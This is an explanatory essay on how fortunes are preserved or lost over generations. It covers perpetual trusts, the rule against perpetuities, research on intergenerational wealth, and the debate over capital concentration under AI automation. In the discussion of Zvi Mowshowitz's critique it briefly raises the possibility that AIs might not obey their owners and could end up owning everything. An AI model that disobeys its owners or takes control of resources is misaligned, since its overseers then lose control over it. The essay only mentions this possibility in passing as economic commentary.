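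Both end dates held, although Franklin's first payment took decades to become a museum in Philadelphia and lawsuits delayed Thellusson's heirs for three years. Nobody had to decide that either fund was large enough. Franklin's first payment was due after a century and Thellusson's fund was due when his last surviving grandson died, so the managers could not postpone either date by saying they weren't ready. Other people also had reason to demand the money. Cities and state governments had claims on Franklin's funds, and Thellusson's descendants were back in court within weeks of the last death in 1856. If Ruth never names her hospitals, nobody will be able to sue on their behalf.

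Two famous wills aren't a representative sample, so they don't show that end dates always hold. Both funds also stayed small enough for governments and courts to handle easily. A £19 million estate with dozens of seats in Parliament might have persuaded Parliament to postpone its end date.

Franklin's money still served a purpose he would have recognised. He meant it for married apprentices with two sureties, and it later helped students at a technical school in Boston and high-school graduates in Philadelphia, who were also young people needing help to start a career. This happened partly because he left so much to the judgment of people who weren't yet born, and partly because they took some notice of what he had wanted.

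Thellusson's purpose is harder to identify. *Winged Riches*, a Times article published at the end of the case, called him a posthumous miser who cared only about attaching his name to three colossal fortunes, not about which descendants got them. He had no charitable aim, and gave no reason why his great-grandchildren should need so much more than his children. He may have wanted to create three great landed families, but the result was two moderately rich heirs. One of them, Charles Sabine Augustus, used his inheritance in the early 1860s to build a new country house at Brodsworth, in Yorkshire, on the estate Thellusson had bought seventy years earlier.

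## The rule against perpetuities and the trusts that escape it

Thellusson tied his accumulation to the lives of nine relatives because English judges would have used the rule against perpetuities to strike down anything much longer. The rule is the traditional limit in English and American law on how far into the future an owner can control who gets private property. Since the 1980s, most American states have abolished it or extended the limit so far that it restricts little.

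### Lives in being plus 21 years

The rule grew out of a quarrel between brothers. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable. The earl left some property to his second son, Henry, on condition that it would pass to the fourth son, Charles, if Henry ever succeeded to Thomas's share. When Henry did, he kept both, so Charles sued him. In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), Lord Nottingham accepted the earl's condition because events would settle it within Thomas's lifetime, but he did not accept that such conditions could bind property indefinitely. Judges took another 150 years to settle exactly how long they could last.

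Under the rule against perpetuities, a future gift is valid only if it is certain from the start to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone then alive, whom lawyers call a "life in being". A gift vests when it becomes certain who is entitled to it.

Suppose Ruth dies and leaves a house in trust for her daughter for life, and then for whichever of her daughter's children reach 21. The daughter is a life in being. Each of her children will either reach 21 or die no later than 21 years after the daughter's death, so the gift is valid.

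Now suppose the children have to reach 25. The daughter might have another baby after Ruth's death and die when the baby is one. That child would need 24 more years to qualify, which is too long. So the gift to the grandchildren is void from the start, even if the daughter already has three teenagers and wants no more children. It would be void even if she were eighty, because the traditional rule assumed that anyone could have a child at any age.

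*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) describes an equally strange case, the unborn widow. A man leaves a fund to his son for life, then to the son's widow for life, then to the son's surviving descendants. The son already has a wife, but he might later marry a woman who wasn't born when his father died, and she might outlive everyone else by decades. The gift to the descendants therefore fails. Lawyers learned to add a clause that saves a gift if they have missed a possibility like this. Many states also changed the rule so that courts could wait to see what happened, for 90 years under a 1986 model law.

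The odd length of the period makes sense because it lets an owner provide for everybody she might know, and for the next generation until they grow up. Later beneficiaries would be strangers to her, and she could only guess at their needs.

Owners can still make the period very long by carefully choosing the lives that measure it. Some English lawyers used all the living descendants of Queen Victoria. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, used his own grandchildren. Apart from small allowances, he held back his estate until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and his heirs divided more than $100 million in 2011.

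### A separate limit on accumulation

The rule concerns when ownership becomes certain, not what happens to the income in the meantime. If Ruth puts a fund in trust for a baby nephew without conditions, his ownership is certain immediately and the gift satisfies the rule. She could still order the trustees to reinvest all the income until he is eighty.

Courts therefore also needed a limit on accumulation, and they used the same period. Gibson held for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Hillyard v. Miller* (1849) that the rule restricts trusts to accumulate income as strictly as it restricts other estates. In England, the Act that followed Thellusson's will had already replaced this limit with shorter ones.

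Gibson quoted a warning that Lord Keeper Guilford gave during the Norfolk litigation. Guilford said that everybody wants to keep an estate in the family, so people would put their estates in trust if the courts that supervised trusts were more lenient than the ordinary courts. He said this might benefit the more lenient courts but "would be destructive of the commonwealth".

Charities have more freedom, since they can last forever. American courts instead ask whether it is reasonable for a particular charity to accumulate for so long, and they would apply that test to Ruth's hospital fund.

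### Whether a beneficiary can refuse to wait

A beneficiary who is certain to get a trust's money may not want to wait for it. In the English case of Saunders v Vautier (1841), a man had left stock in trust for Daniel Vautier and ordered that the dividends be added to the capital until Vautier was 25. Vautier asked for everything when he turned 21, and the court gave it to him. Nobody else had any claim to the stock, so the delay protected only Vautier, and an adult can normally do what he likes with his own property.

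The Massachusetts court took the opposite view in Claflin v Claflin (1889). A father had left his son money in instalments, with the last due when the son turned 30. The son wanted it sooner, and again nobody else had a claim, but the court made him wait. It saw no reason why a father who could lawfully have left his son nothing couldn't delay the payments.

The English judges started from the rights of the person who receives property, while the American judges started from the rights of the person who gives it away. The American approach has some merit when the beneficiary is a reckless 22-year-old, but it is harder to defend when a sensible man of 29 has to follow the instructions of a father who last saw him as a child.

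Each of these cases involved a single known adult. If part of a fund might belong to children who aren't born yet, even in England the living beneficiaries can't break the trust by themselves, because a court would have to consent for the unborn. The rule against perpetuities helps because it eventually settles who all the owners are. Without it, there may always be somebody unborn who hasn't agreed. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that once the rule's period ends, the known beneficiaries of an American trust can end it, whatever the person who set it up wanted. Under Claflin, a dead owner could therefore make his family wait for perhaps a century, but not much longer.

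An existing hospital that Ruth had named as the sole owner of her fund could probably rely on Saunders v Vautier.

### Jonathan Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, thought governments could abolish taxes if somebody saved for long enough. The United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975) quotes his 1912 article, which proposed extending the plan behind Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia. In a will he signed in 1913, he correctly calculated that one cent invested at 4% would become a thousand trillion dollars in 1,000 years. He seems to have kept to the plan even though he noted that all the property in the world was then worth less than one trillion dollars.

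Holdeen signed about 186 trust agreements. *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979) describes five that Holdeen made between 1945 and 1955 to benefit Pennsylvania, each meant to last between 500 and 1,000 years. He chose Pennsylvania over his home state because he hoped its courts would be more willing to approve the plan.

He required some spending along the way. Under the 1945 trust, the trustees had to pay out 1/500 of each year's income, multiplied by the number of years since July 1944. That comes to 2% of the income after ten years, 20% after a century and 50% after 250 years. In 2444 the state would receive the whole fund for education or other public purposes.

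Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power” of the Holdeen Trusts*, which quotes a 1996 Philadelphia Inquirer report, puts Holdeen's contributions at $2.8 million and his forecast at quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. At a steady 5%, with the payments rising as he planned, $2.8 million would grow to about $600 billion in 500 years. Over 1,000 years, with the payments rising half as fast, it would grow to about $130 quadrillion. His forecast was therefore arithmetically plausible for the longer trusts, though no economy could have held that much wealth.

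The US tax authority suspected Holdeen of a scheme to avoid tax and benefit his family. It argued that the trusts' income still belonged to him for tax purposes, or else that the trusts themselves owed tax on it. Juries, trial judges and an appeal court reached different answers for different trusts. By March 1970, three years after Holdeen's death, 92 related cases were pending in the Tax Court.

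In 1975 the Tax Court decided that the trusts were genuine and that most of the disputed income wasn't Holdeen's. The two charitable trusts it used as test cases owed no tax either, because Pennsylvania law didn't allow such long accumulations. All their income had therefore belonged to someone else from the beginning, and there was no accumulated income to tax.

Holdeen had named the American Unitarian Association, a church body, to receive the small yearly payments and any income that the trustees couldn't lawfully accumulate. Church officials accepted this while he was alive, but in 1971 their successors sued for all the income. They argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give Holdeen's descendants, who were to run them, unimaginable power. In 1977 a Philadelphia judge agreed that the scheme was "visionary, unreasonable and socially and economically unsound".

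By the time the case reached Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in 1979, nobody was defending the full 500 years. The court had already rejected a 400-year charitable accumulation in 1964, and the trustees only wanted the judges to "prune" the scheme. Pennsylvania, which stood to inherit everything in 2444, wanted the income that had already built up. It argued for banning only future accumulation, but Justice Roberts held that the orders to accumulate had been void since Holdeen made them. The Unitarians received the accumulated income because Holdeen had provided for this possibility.

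One estimate before the court valued the five trusts at more than $12 million. Mises Wire gives a figure of more than $20 million and reports that the church then received about $1 million a year. The last disputes ended in a settlement in 1996.

Holdeen had apparently included the Unitarians to help make his plan lawful, but they later defeated it in court. They could sue because they were already entitled to some of the income. Even so, the trustees accumulated income for 26 years before the Unitarians sued, and Roberts says the ruling came late simply because no interested party had brought the matter to court sooner.

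### How American states gave up the rule

South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983 with a thirteen-word statute. In *Trust the Process*, Kraning (2025) finds little sign that legislators wanted to attract trusts. They seem to have acted for the Homestake Mining Company, which ran a gold mine in the Black Hills and wanted to operate for more than 100 years. Idaho and Wisconsin had already dropped the rule, and few people outside those states noticed.

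A federal tax changed this. When a rich American dies, the estate tax applies to property she could have passed on. Before 1986 a family could avoid it by giving a child, and then a grandchild, the income from a fund for life. Neither owned the capital, so no tax was due when either died. In 1986 Congress closed this loophole with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted the first $1 million that each person gave. The exemption had risen to $12.92 million by 2023.

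If a donor puts the exempt amount in a trust, the money and all its later growth stay free of these taxes for as long as the trust lasts. Congress set no time limit and left how long a trust can last to state law, so the exemption can last forever in a state without the rule against perpetuities.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach repeat a practitioner's illustration, though they doubt its assumptions. At 5% a year, $1 million in an exempt trust becomes $131.5 million after a century. If the government instead takes 47% every 25 years, the family is left with about $10.4 million.

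Delaware abolished the rule for trusts in 1995. The official summary of its bill said that Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had gained a competitive advantage. Other states followed, some with no limit and some with limits so long that they hardly count. A bill in the Alaska Legislature, for example, allowed 1,000 years for using a power to choose who gets the property.

| Jurisdiction | Limit for new private trusts |
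|---|---|
| Traditional rule | Lives in being plus 21 years |
| England, since April 2010 | 125 years |
| Queensland, since August 2025 | 125 years |
| Nevada, by 2005 | 365 years |
| Utah and Wyoming, by 2005 | 1,000 years |
| South Dakota | None |

According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most American states allowed perpetual or effectively perpetual trusts by about 2013.

Local banks and lawyers pushed for these laws. A donor who wants to use another state's law usually appoints a trustee there, which makes courts elsewhere more likely to respect her choice. A $10 million trust paid $67,500 a year in fees under one Chicago firm's 2004 price list. The states collected no fee for a new trust, and the most successful ones didn't tax the income of trusts from other states. Guilford had worried about a court that would gain business by being lenient, and in South Dakota and Delaware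 the gain went mostly to trust companies.

England took a more cautious course. Its 2009 Act gives new trusts a single period of 125 years and lets private trusts accumulate income throughout, but charities can generally accumulate for only 21 years. Unlike a private trust, a charity never has to end, so without this limit it could save forever. If Ruth set up two English funds, the one for her descendants could grow for 125 years, while the one for hospitals would have to start spending its income much sooner.

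### How much money moved

Private trusts don't appear in any public register, but many banks and other financial institutions must report their trust holdings to federal regulators. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach collected these reports for each state from 1985 to 2003. Using a method called differences-in-differences, they compared how much trust assets grew in states after they abolished the rule with growth over the same years in states that kept it, and treated the difference as the effect of abolition. This comparison avoids counting growth from rising share prices, which would have happened anyway, as an effect of abolition. They also allowed for population, income and other changes in trust law.

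Abolition added an average of about $6 billion, or 20%, to a state's reported trust assets. Seventeen states abolished the rule during the period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved, about a tenth of all the trust assets that institutions reported in 2003. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts saw no noticeable increase. Maryland, which abolished the rule in 1998 but kept such a tax, never managed to compete with Delaware.

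A bank merger can distort the results of this method by shifting trust assets from one state to another on paper. The researchers found such a merger in Massachusetts and Rhode Island and left out the affected years for those states. They also checked the size of the average account, which a merger should distort less, and found that it rose by about $200,000. The $100 billion is still only a central estimate. In a co-written post on The Volokh Conspiracy, one of the two researchers argues that it is too low for later years because the data stop in 2003 and exclude trustees that don't report to federal bank regulators.

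South Dakota's trust companies held $104 billion in 2011 and $607 billion in 2021, according to Kraning, which is growth of about 19% a year. Abolishing the rule explains only part of this growth, because the state also has no income tax and keeps trusts secret. Foreign owners gained another reason to use its trusts when other countries began exchanging information about bank customers under a system the United States hasn't joined.

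### Do people want to rule forever?

A donor might want a perpetual trust to save tax, or to control her family after her death. Researchers can separate these motives because three states, Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin, had abolished the rule before Congress created the tax advantage. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's *Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006) found that abolition brought states no extra trust business in those earlier years. In 1985 the average trust account was worth $393,000 nationally, but $224,000 in Idaho, $228,000 in South Dakota and $257,000 in Wisconsin.

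Few people, then, seem to have cared enough about controlling their wealth forever to move it. But people may not have known they could. Citibank later sent two specialists round the country to advertise South Dakota trusts, and from 1995 to 2001 they averaged 125 speeches a year. A well-drafted trust under the old rule could also already last about a century, which may have seemed long enough to owners who wanted control. Tax still looks like the main motive for most families.

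This matters for Ruth because the tax advantage depends on leaving the money in the trust. Property that stays in an exempt trust never faces estate tax, but once the trustee pays it to a daughter, the tax can apply when she dies. Income tax created the opposite incentive, since trusts reached the top rates quickly and could often reduce the tax by paying income out each year. For a perpetual trust, though, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think it can make sense to accept higher income tax now to avoid a larger tax later. Each generation may therefore have a tax reason to leave the fund for the next.

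### Living people with power to amend

Defenders of perpetual trusts argue that owners should be free to decide what happens to their property. They add that the old rule is no longer needed for one of its main purposes, keeping land on the market, because a modern trust usually holds shares that the trustee can sell at any time. The rule also voided harmless gifts because of absurd possibilities, such as that a man's eventual widow had not yet been born when the gift was made. Defenders also say that donors who expect unforeseen changes can plan for them.

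The last argument is the strongest because modern trusts often give living people considerable power. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach describe a trust in which a mother gives her daughter the income for life and the power to decide which descendants get the capital. The daughter can give them the capital outright, which ends the trust, or pass it on in new trusts with similar powers.

South Dakota added other ways to change a trust. Since 1997 a donor has been able to name a trust protector, who is not the trustee but may have power to replace the trustee or amend the terms. Since 2007 a trustee with enough discretion has been able to move the property into a new trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. Turgot's complaint about leper hospitals without lepers would be much weaker against a foundation with a sensible protector.

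But a donor who wants to control her great-great-grandchildren can leave these powers out of the trust, and in South Dakota the rule against perpetuities no longer guarantees that her control will end. The people who hold the powers may also not want to use them. A trustee who closes a trust loses the fees. Roberts thought that Holdeen's trustees had an interest only in keeping the trusts going, and refused to hear their appeal. Even a daughter who is free to withdraw the capital may have an accountant who advises her every year to leave it in the trust.

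Critics also object that legislatures abolished the rule with hardly any debate about its merits. The first people to benefit from abolition are usually the donor's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of her genes and whom she will probably never meet. She knows nothing about their needs, and under the old rule she could already provide for the living relatives she does know.

Neither side has much evidence about what perpetual trusts eventually do. The figures for South Dakota and the other states measure how much money trustees hold, not how much they spend, so they don't show whether a trust supports three generations or reinvests everything. The trusts created in the boom after Delaware's law are also too new to have outlived the old rule's limit, which would have let a trust from 1995 last until about the 2090s.

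## Family fortunes across generations

The perpetual trusts of the 1990s are too recent to show what distant descendants do with money they can't easily spend. But most rich families in history left their wealth to their children outright and hoped the children would look after it. Those heirs could stop accumulating whenever they liked, and tax and probate records show how rich they were.

An old saying holds that wealthy families go from shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations. Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes similarly concluded in 1986 that nearly all the earnings advantages of ancestors disappear within three generations. Economists usually reached that conclusion by comparing parents with their children and multiplying the result across generations they had not observed. This method can't establish whether fortunes last, and neither can counts of family firms, because a family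 that sells its company at a good price no longer has the firm but still has the fortune.

### What is left of a tenfold advantage

The multiplication uses the intergenerational elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.7 and one family is 1% richer than another, its children will on average be 0.7% richer than the other's. An elasticity of 0 would mean that parents' wealth made no difference to their children's, and an elasticity of 1 would mean that the full percentage gap passed to the children.

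Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another. At 0.7, its children are 10^0.7, or about five times, as rich. The next generation's advantage is 10^(0.7 × 0.7), and so on:

| | Elasticity 0.43 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 10 times as rich | 10 times | 10 times |
| After one generation | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10 |
| After two | 1.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| After three | 1.2 | 2.2 | 10 |

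The old saying is roughly right at 0.43, but at 0.7 the great-grandchildren are still more than twice as rich as their neighbours. These are averages over many families, so a particular heir may well go bankrupt or make a second fortune.

### Rare surnames in English probate records

The figures of 0.43 and slightly above 0.7 come from the same English families. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) followed 634 surnames, such as Bazalgette and Angerstein, that were each held by no more than 40 people in the 1881 census. They treated everyone with the same surname as one family. They estimated the wealth at death of 21,618 people using a central registry that has recorded the value of every estate in England and Wales above a legal minimum since 1858. For people who left too little to appear in the registry, they assumed an estate of half the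 minimum. The version published in 2015 uses a smaller sample of 18,869 people.

They sorted the names by average wealth at death between 1858 and 1887, and used nothing that happened later. People called Brown, an ordinary name with ordinary wealth, served as the comparison. Their averages, which they report in logarithms, convert to these multiples of typical wealth at death:

| Year of death | Rich surnames | Prosperous surnames |
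|---|---|---|
| 1858–1887 | 187 times | 21 times |
| 1888–1917 | 27 | 12 |
| 1918–1952 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 1953–1987 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1999–2011 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

This table offers evidence both that great fortunes vanish and that they last. The wealth of people with the rich names collapsed from 187 times the typical level to about four times. Yet after more than a century of industrial decline, two world wars and the welfare state, people with those names still died much richer than average.

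For about a fifth of the sample, Clark and Cummins could also identify the father. Comparing fathers with their own children gave an elasticity of only 0.43. Comparing whole groups of surnames from one generation to the next gave about 0.74. They explain the gap by splitting wealth into two parts:

wealth = underlying status + luck

Underlying status passes to the next generation with an elasticity of about 0.72, but luck doesn't pass on at all. Suppose a solicitor puts his savings into a worthless mine and dies poor. His children still benefit from his education and friends, so they do better than his estate would suggest. Comparing him only with his own children therefore makes inheritance look weaker than it is. In an average over hundreds of people with rare surnames, good and bad luck cancel out.

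If wealth passed on at 0.43 per generation, the elasticity between grandparents and grandchildren would be 0.43², or about 0.18, and one generation further back it would be 0.08. Under this explanation, in which a hidden status passes on at 0.72, the figures should be about 0.31 and 0.23. Clark and Cummins found 0.29 and 0.26, so the three-generation rule seems to have come from multiplying a number that was too low.

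Raj Chetty and colleagues argue that distinctive surnames pick out ethnic and other social groups, so Clark's method measures how fast those groups converge, which can be slower than the rate for individual families. Other researchers have failed to confirm some of Clark's wider predictions about social status.

Even if Clark and Cummins are right, their result is less encouraging for Ruth than it looks, because they explain it by a family's lasting ability to get rich again. A Victorian banker's descendants may be well off because they became surgeons, long after the family spent his fortune. Ruth wants a particular sum of money to build the hospitals, and having talented descendants doesn't ensure that it will.

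### Florence after six centuries

In 1427, short of money after wars with Milan, Florence surveyed the property and occupations of its households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey with those of Florence's 2011 taxpayers. They estimated the average earnings and wealth for each surname in 1427, then checked how well these predicted the earnings and wealth of 2011 taxpayers with the same surname.

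The elasticity of descendants' earnings with respect to their ancestors' earnings was about 0.04. Someone whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earns about 5% more than someone whose ancestors were at the 10th. The same comparison for property wealth gives a difference of 12%. Descendants of families with many lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths are also more likely to work in those occupations.

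A 12% advantage is small, but it is surprising that any advantage remained after six centuries, or about twenty generations. If the elasticity were 0.7 per generation, it would fall below 0.001 over that period. An elasticity of 0.04 over the whole period requires an average of about 0.85 per generation. Barone and Mocetti think the advantage lasted because hardly anybody moved up or down in the fifteenth century, and they find that mobility was much lower then than it is now.

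Nobody can prove that a Florentine taxpayer in 2011 descends from a namesake in 1427, so Barone and Mocetti call such taxpayers "pseudo-descendants". Wrong matches would normally make the link between generations look weaker than it is. When they gave more weight to rare names and to names found mainly in Florence, the link became slightly stronger. Families that died out or moved away are a bigger worry, because they can't appear in the 2011 records. However, the surnames that survived had roughly the same wealth in 1427 as those that didn't.

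### What Swedish heirs did with the money

Surnames can't show what happened to a particular inheritance. Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, used Swedish government records to follow heirs after they inherited. The average heir used up the inheritance within a decade, but wealthy heirs kept theirs intact.

Nekoei and Seim found that rich heirs kept more of their inheritances than ordinary heirs because they earned higher returns. Differences in consumption and work didn't explain the gap. Suppose two heirs each inherit 100 and withdraw 10 a year. One keeps the money in an account that pays nothing, and it is gone after ten years. The other earns 10% a year and still has 100 to leave to the next generation, although both withdrew the same amount each year.

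A second Swedish study, *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, found that inheritances lower the Gini coefficient of wealth by 5 to 10%. The Gini runs from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It falls because poorer heirs inherit more relative to what they already had, even though richer heirs inherit more money. What heirs do afterwards undoes part of this effect, as one would expect if the small inheritances run out first.

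### How fortunes disappear

Dividing a fortune among heirs shrinks each share even if nobody makes a mistake. If everybody has three children, a founder has 27 great-grandchildren. For each of them to be as rich as the founder was, the fortune has to grow by 3.7% a year for ninety years, after inflation, taxes and family spending. Families have sometimes avoided this by leaving nearly everything to one child, as Thellusson tried to do in each of his three lines, though this can cause family quarrels.

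When people think about how family fortunes are lost, they usually think of spending. Unlike the other causes, spending gets somebody something for the money. If Ruth's daughter spends the fund on yachts, the hospitals never open, but at least a living person has decided what the wealth is for.

Inheritance tax seems to have done less damage to family fortunes than its rates would suggest. The top rate in Britain was 4.1% for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and averaged 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993. A fortune that loses 69% every thirty years has to grow by 4% a year to keep its size. Yet Clark and Cummins found wealth as persistent among the heavily taxed generations as among the lightly taxed ones. Few estates paid the top rate on everything, and parents could avoid much of the tax by giving money away early. Clark and Cummins's own explanation would also predict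 some recovery, since the tax doesn't take away an heir's education.

The Swedish results suggest that bad investment matters at least as much as extravagance. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, from June 2026, the podcaster Patel wondered why the Rockefellers don't own everything by now. He answered that a few companies create most of the economy's growth, and before index funds existed an heir could easily miss them all. He thinks the heirs would be trillionaires if the family's fortune had kept pace with the economy. That probably overstates the case, because it leaves out everything they spent, gave away and paid in tax, but bad investments alone can still make an heir fall behind.

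War and expropriation can take everything a family owns at once. The English families in the probate records never lived under an occupying army or a revolutionary government, so we can learn little about this risk from them. In Florence, some link between the positions of ancestors and descendants survived six centuries of upheaval. But ownership of a particular asset, such as the monastery land that Henry VIII seized, is more fragile than a family's general position.

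### When capital can grow without workers

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, thinks most of these causes could weaken together. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps rising until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when rich people accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. They compare this to a desert where a few people own the wells. If every owner digs more wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls and everyone else benefits.

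If machines could do all the work, adding more would remain useful no matter how many already existed. Capital could then multiply without pushing up wages, and nearly all income would go to its owners. In the United States today, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think it is well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they expect the Gini coefficient for income to settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. If some people saved more than others, income inequality would keep rising.

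They expect several of the old causes of dissipation to fade:

- Bad investment matters less, because everybody with the same budget can buy equally good advice from an AI.
- War and upheaval matter less if AI helps to lock in a more stable world.
- New founders stop displacing old families, since the entrepreneurs will be machines that somebody already owns.
- Division among heirs would stop if owners never died.

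Spending would then be the only important limit on family fortunes, and it would be far more dangerous to the family than it is now. An heir who wastes half her money today can get a job, and her children can become surgeons. If wages were negligible, her remaining capital would grow only as fast as everyone else's, so she and her descendants would stay half as rich as they would have been. The pull back towards the average that the elasticity reflects came mostly from work. Without it, the third column of the first table, in which a tenfold advantage lasts forever, becomes a reasonable description.

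Trammell and Patel expect families to put more effort into stopping their heirs from spending. Trusts already do this to some extent, and an AI may be easier to bind to a policy than a human trustee. Some people want their descendants or a favourite cause to own a noticeable share of the future. Trammell and Patel advise those who aren't yet among the richest to start accumulating early and take unusually large risks, which will probably ruin them but offer their only hope of catching up. They advise those who do reach the top to save almost everything, balance growth against the danger of losing everything, and "try hard to tie your hands and the hands of your inheritors."

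For the richest families, this is a recipe for permanent deferral. Ruth's fund might survive everything that ruined earlier fortunes and still build nothing.

Ordinary heirs might do better than they did in Sweden if everybody had good advice, because the rich would lose one of their advantages. But they might do worse, because the fastest-growing companies may stay private, where only large investors can buy shares. The privately held part of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The poorer half of Americans also have about half their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely ill-suited to profit from automation.

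### Would the dynasties keep their property?

In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay's conclusion clearly follows from its premises, but he objects to its unstated premises, such as that humans go on owning the capital, understand their own decisions, and live under a legal system that respects property on the scale of galaxies. He expects the best AI investors to end up with everything if AIs are allowed to own things, and doubts that an economy run by AIs could function if they aren't. He also finds it odd to worry about inheritance in a world that has presumably cured ageing.

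AIs might not obey their owners, and courts might not protect property. This is a serious objection to predicting who will own the galaxies, but it is less damaging to the narrower claim about dissipation. If AIs do obey their owners and courts do protect property, the families who never spend would still outgrow the rest, and if the owners never die, no careless heir would inherit the fortune and squander it.

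Zvi isn't troubled by inequality in itself, though he accepts that great wealth tends to turn into power. He imagines one person with a million dollars and a nice apartment and another with the Andromeda galaxy, and asks what the second person is going to do with it. The question is worth asking Ruth too, because an owner who can't answer it is probably no longer saving for any purpose.

### Would the capital keep growing?

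The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, attacks the economics. For workers' share of income to fall to zero, he argues, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task or capital must grow without limit. The second requires the return on a new machine to stay above a hurdle forever:

return before depreciation > depreciation + impatience

This is the comparison between r and ρ that kept Ruth waiting, but it also counts the depreciation of her machines. Albrecht points out that rapid progress raises the return a machine must earn, because next year's chip makes this year's less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% for waiting, a machine that costs $100 has to bring in more than $33 a year. If the return drops below that, people stop adding to the stock of machines. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70%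 or 80%, which would be an enormous change but wouldn't make workers irrelevant.

His argument is strong against the idea that capital must grow without limit, but it is a much weaker reason to expect dynasties to stop accumulating. His basic model assumes that savers are equally impatient. If they aren't, a family that wants only a 1% return for waiting will keep buying machines after everybody else has stopped, and may eventually own most of them even if the total no longer grows. Other people would still earn wages, though, so a ruined heir could recover.

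Albrecht also thinks that the progressive capital tax Trammell and Patel recommend would hurt workers for as long as production depends on labor. Savers who insist on a certain after-tax return would save less until they got it, so there would be fewer machines and the people who work with them would earn less. Trammell and Patel agree that their tax would slow growth, but they consider it worth it because they see almost no other way to limit inequality once wages are no longer a significant source of income. The disagreement is partly about whether to design taxes for the next few decades or for the period after them.

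### What the authors said later

In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added several notes to their essay. In one, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, could avoid discouraging saving. But they argue that ownership would still become completely concentrated in the long run, because big investors earn more. The day after Albrecht's article appeared, they added a definition of full automation under which production doesn't need people to work, though they may still do so and even earn very high wages. This is a milder claim than saying labour becomes worthless.

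By June, Trammell considered the effect on wages an open question. If people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough, they might spend most of their money on things they want a human to provide, and workers' share of income could stay high. He still expects new kinds of machine-made goods to keep people spending on what machines make. He also noted that investing in the whole market is already fairly easy, and guessed that it will get easier.

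In the same conversation, the economist Alex Imas doubted that many people want to accumulate forever. He thought people eventually have enough, or they want admiration, which is why the industrial magnates built libraries. Patel replied that the magnates built them because they were going to die. Trammell added that some people would already happily keep their wealth forever, but they haven't taken over because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas conceded that if wealth becomes concentrated enough, a few such people might be enough.

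Trammell and Patel suggest a direct remedy of requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law already requires of foundations. They admit that some owners would meet the target by "spending" on research that is really investment. Zvi doubts that anybody could define spending well enough in such an economy, and fears that owners would destroy huge amounts of resources just to comply. Ruth could comply by building hospitals, but her neighbour could also comply by burning fuel worth the same amount.

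## Foundations and endowments that decide when to spend

The American law that makes foundations spend a minimum each year doesn't apply to schools. One of these schools, the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, has become richer than the Ford Foundation. It has about 2,100 pupils from poor families, and its endowment includes a controlling stake in the Hershey Company. Its managers have always known what the money is for, and they can admit more children whenever income allows.

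### Milton Hershey's heirs

Milton Hershey had no children, and in 1923 he said he had decided to make the orphan boys of the United States his heirs. He and his wife Catherine had founded Milton Hershey School in 1909 with 486 acres of farmland. In November 1918 he added 5,000 shares in his company, according to the school's *Milton Hershey’s History with The New York Times*. He later remarked that other rich men wait until they die and then tell others what to do, but he preferred to carry out his will while he was alive.

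Under the founding deed, the managers may spend only the income from the endowment, such as rents, interest and dividends, and must keep the capital forever. They may admit more children as the income grows, but the Hersheys didn't specify how many. A state judge concluded in 1999 that the couple had wanted the school to care for as many children as the income would permit.

Fernandez and Keith (2021), in *America’s richest school serves low-income kids*, found that the Milton Hershey School had spent less than its income in most years since 1909. Fortune magazine noticed an "embarrassingly large surplus" as early as 1934, while Hershey was still alive. In 1999 the school had about as many pupils as in the 1950s. Over the next twenty years, the number of pupils roughly doubled, while assets grew from $4.5 billion to more than $17 billion (Spotlight PA, 2021). Pupil numbers therefore grew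 about 3.5% a year and assets about 7%. In 2021 administrators planned to reach 2,300 pupils within a few years, but the school's *Brown & Gold Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists 2,157.

Board members blame the deed for the unspent money, and it barred them from spending about $16 billion of the $17.4 billion. But it doesn't explain why they hadn't spent the other $1.2 billion, which was income. The trustee, Hershey Trust Company, says in *How We Fund the Milton Hershey School* that income has exceeded what the school required. But the managers decide how many children to admit, so they also decide what the school requires.

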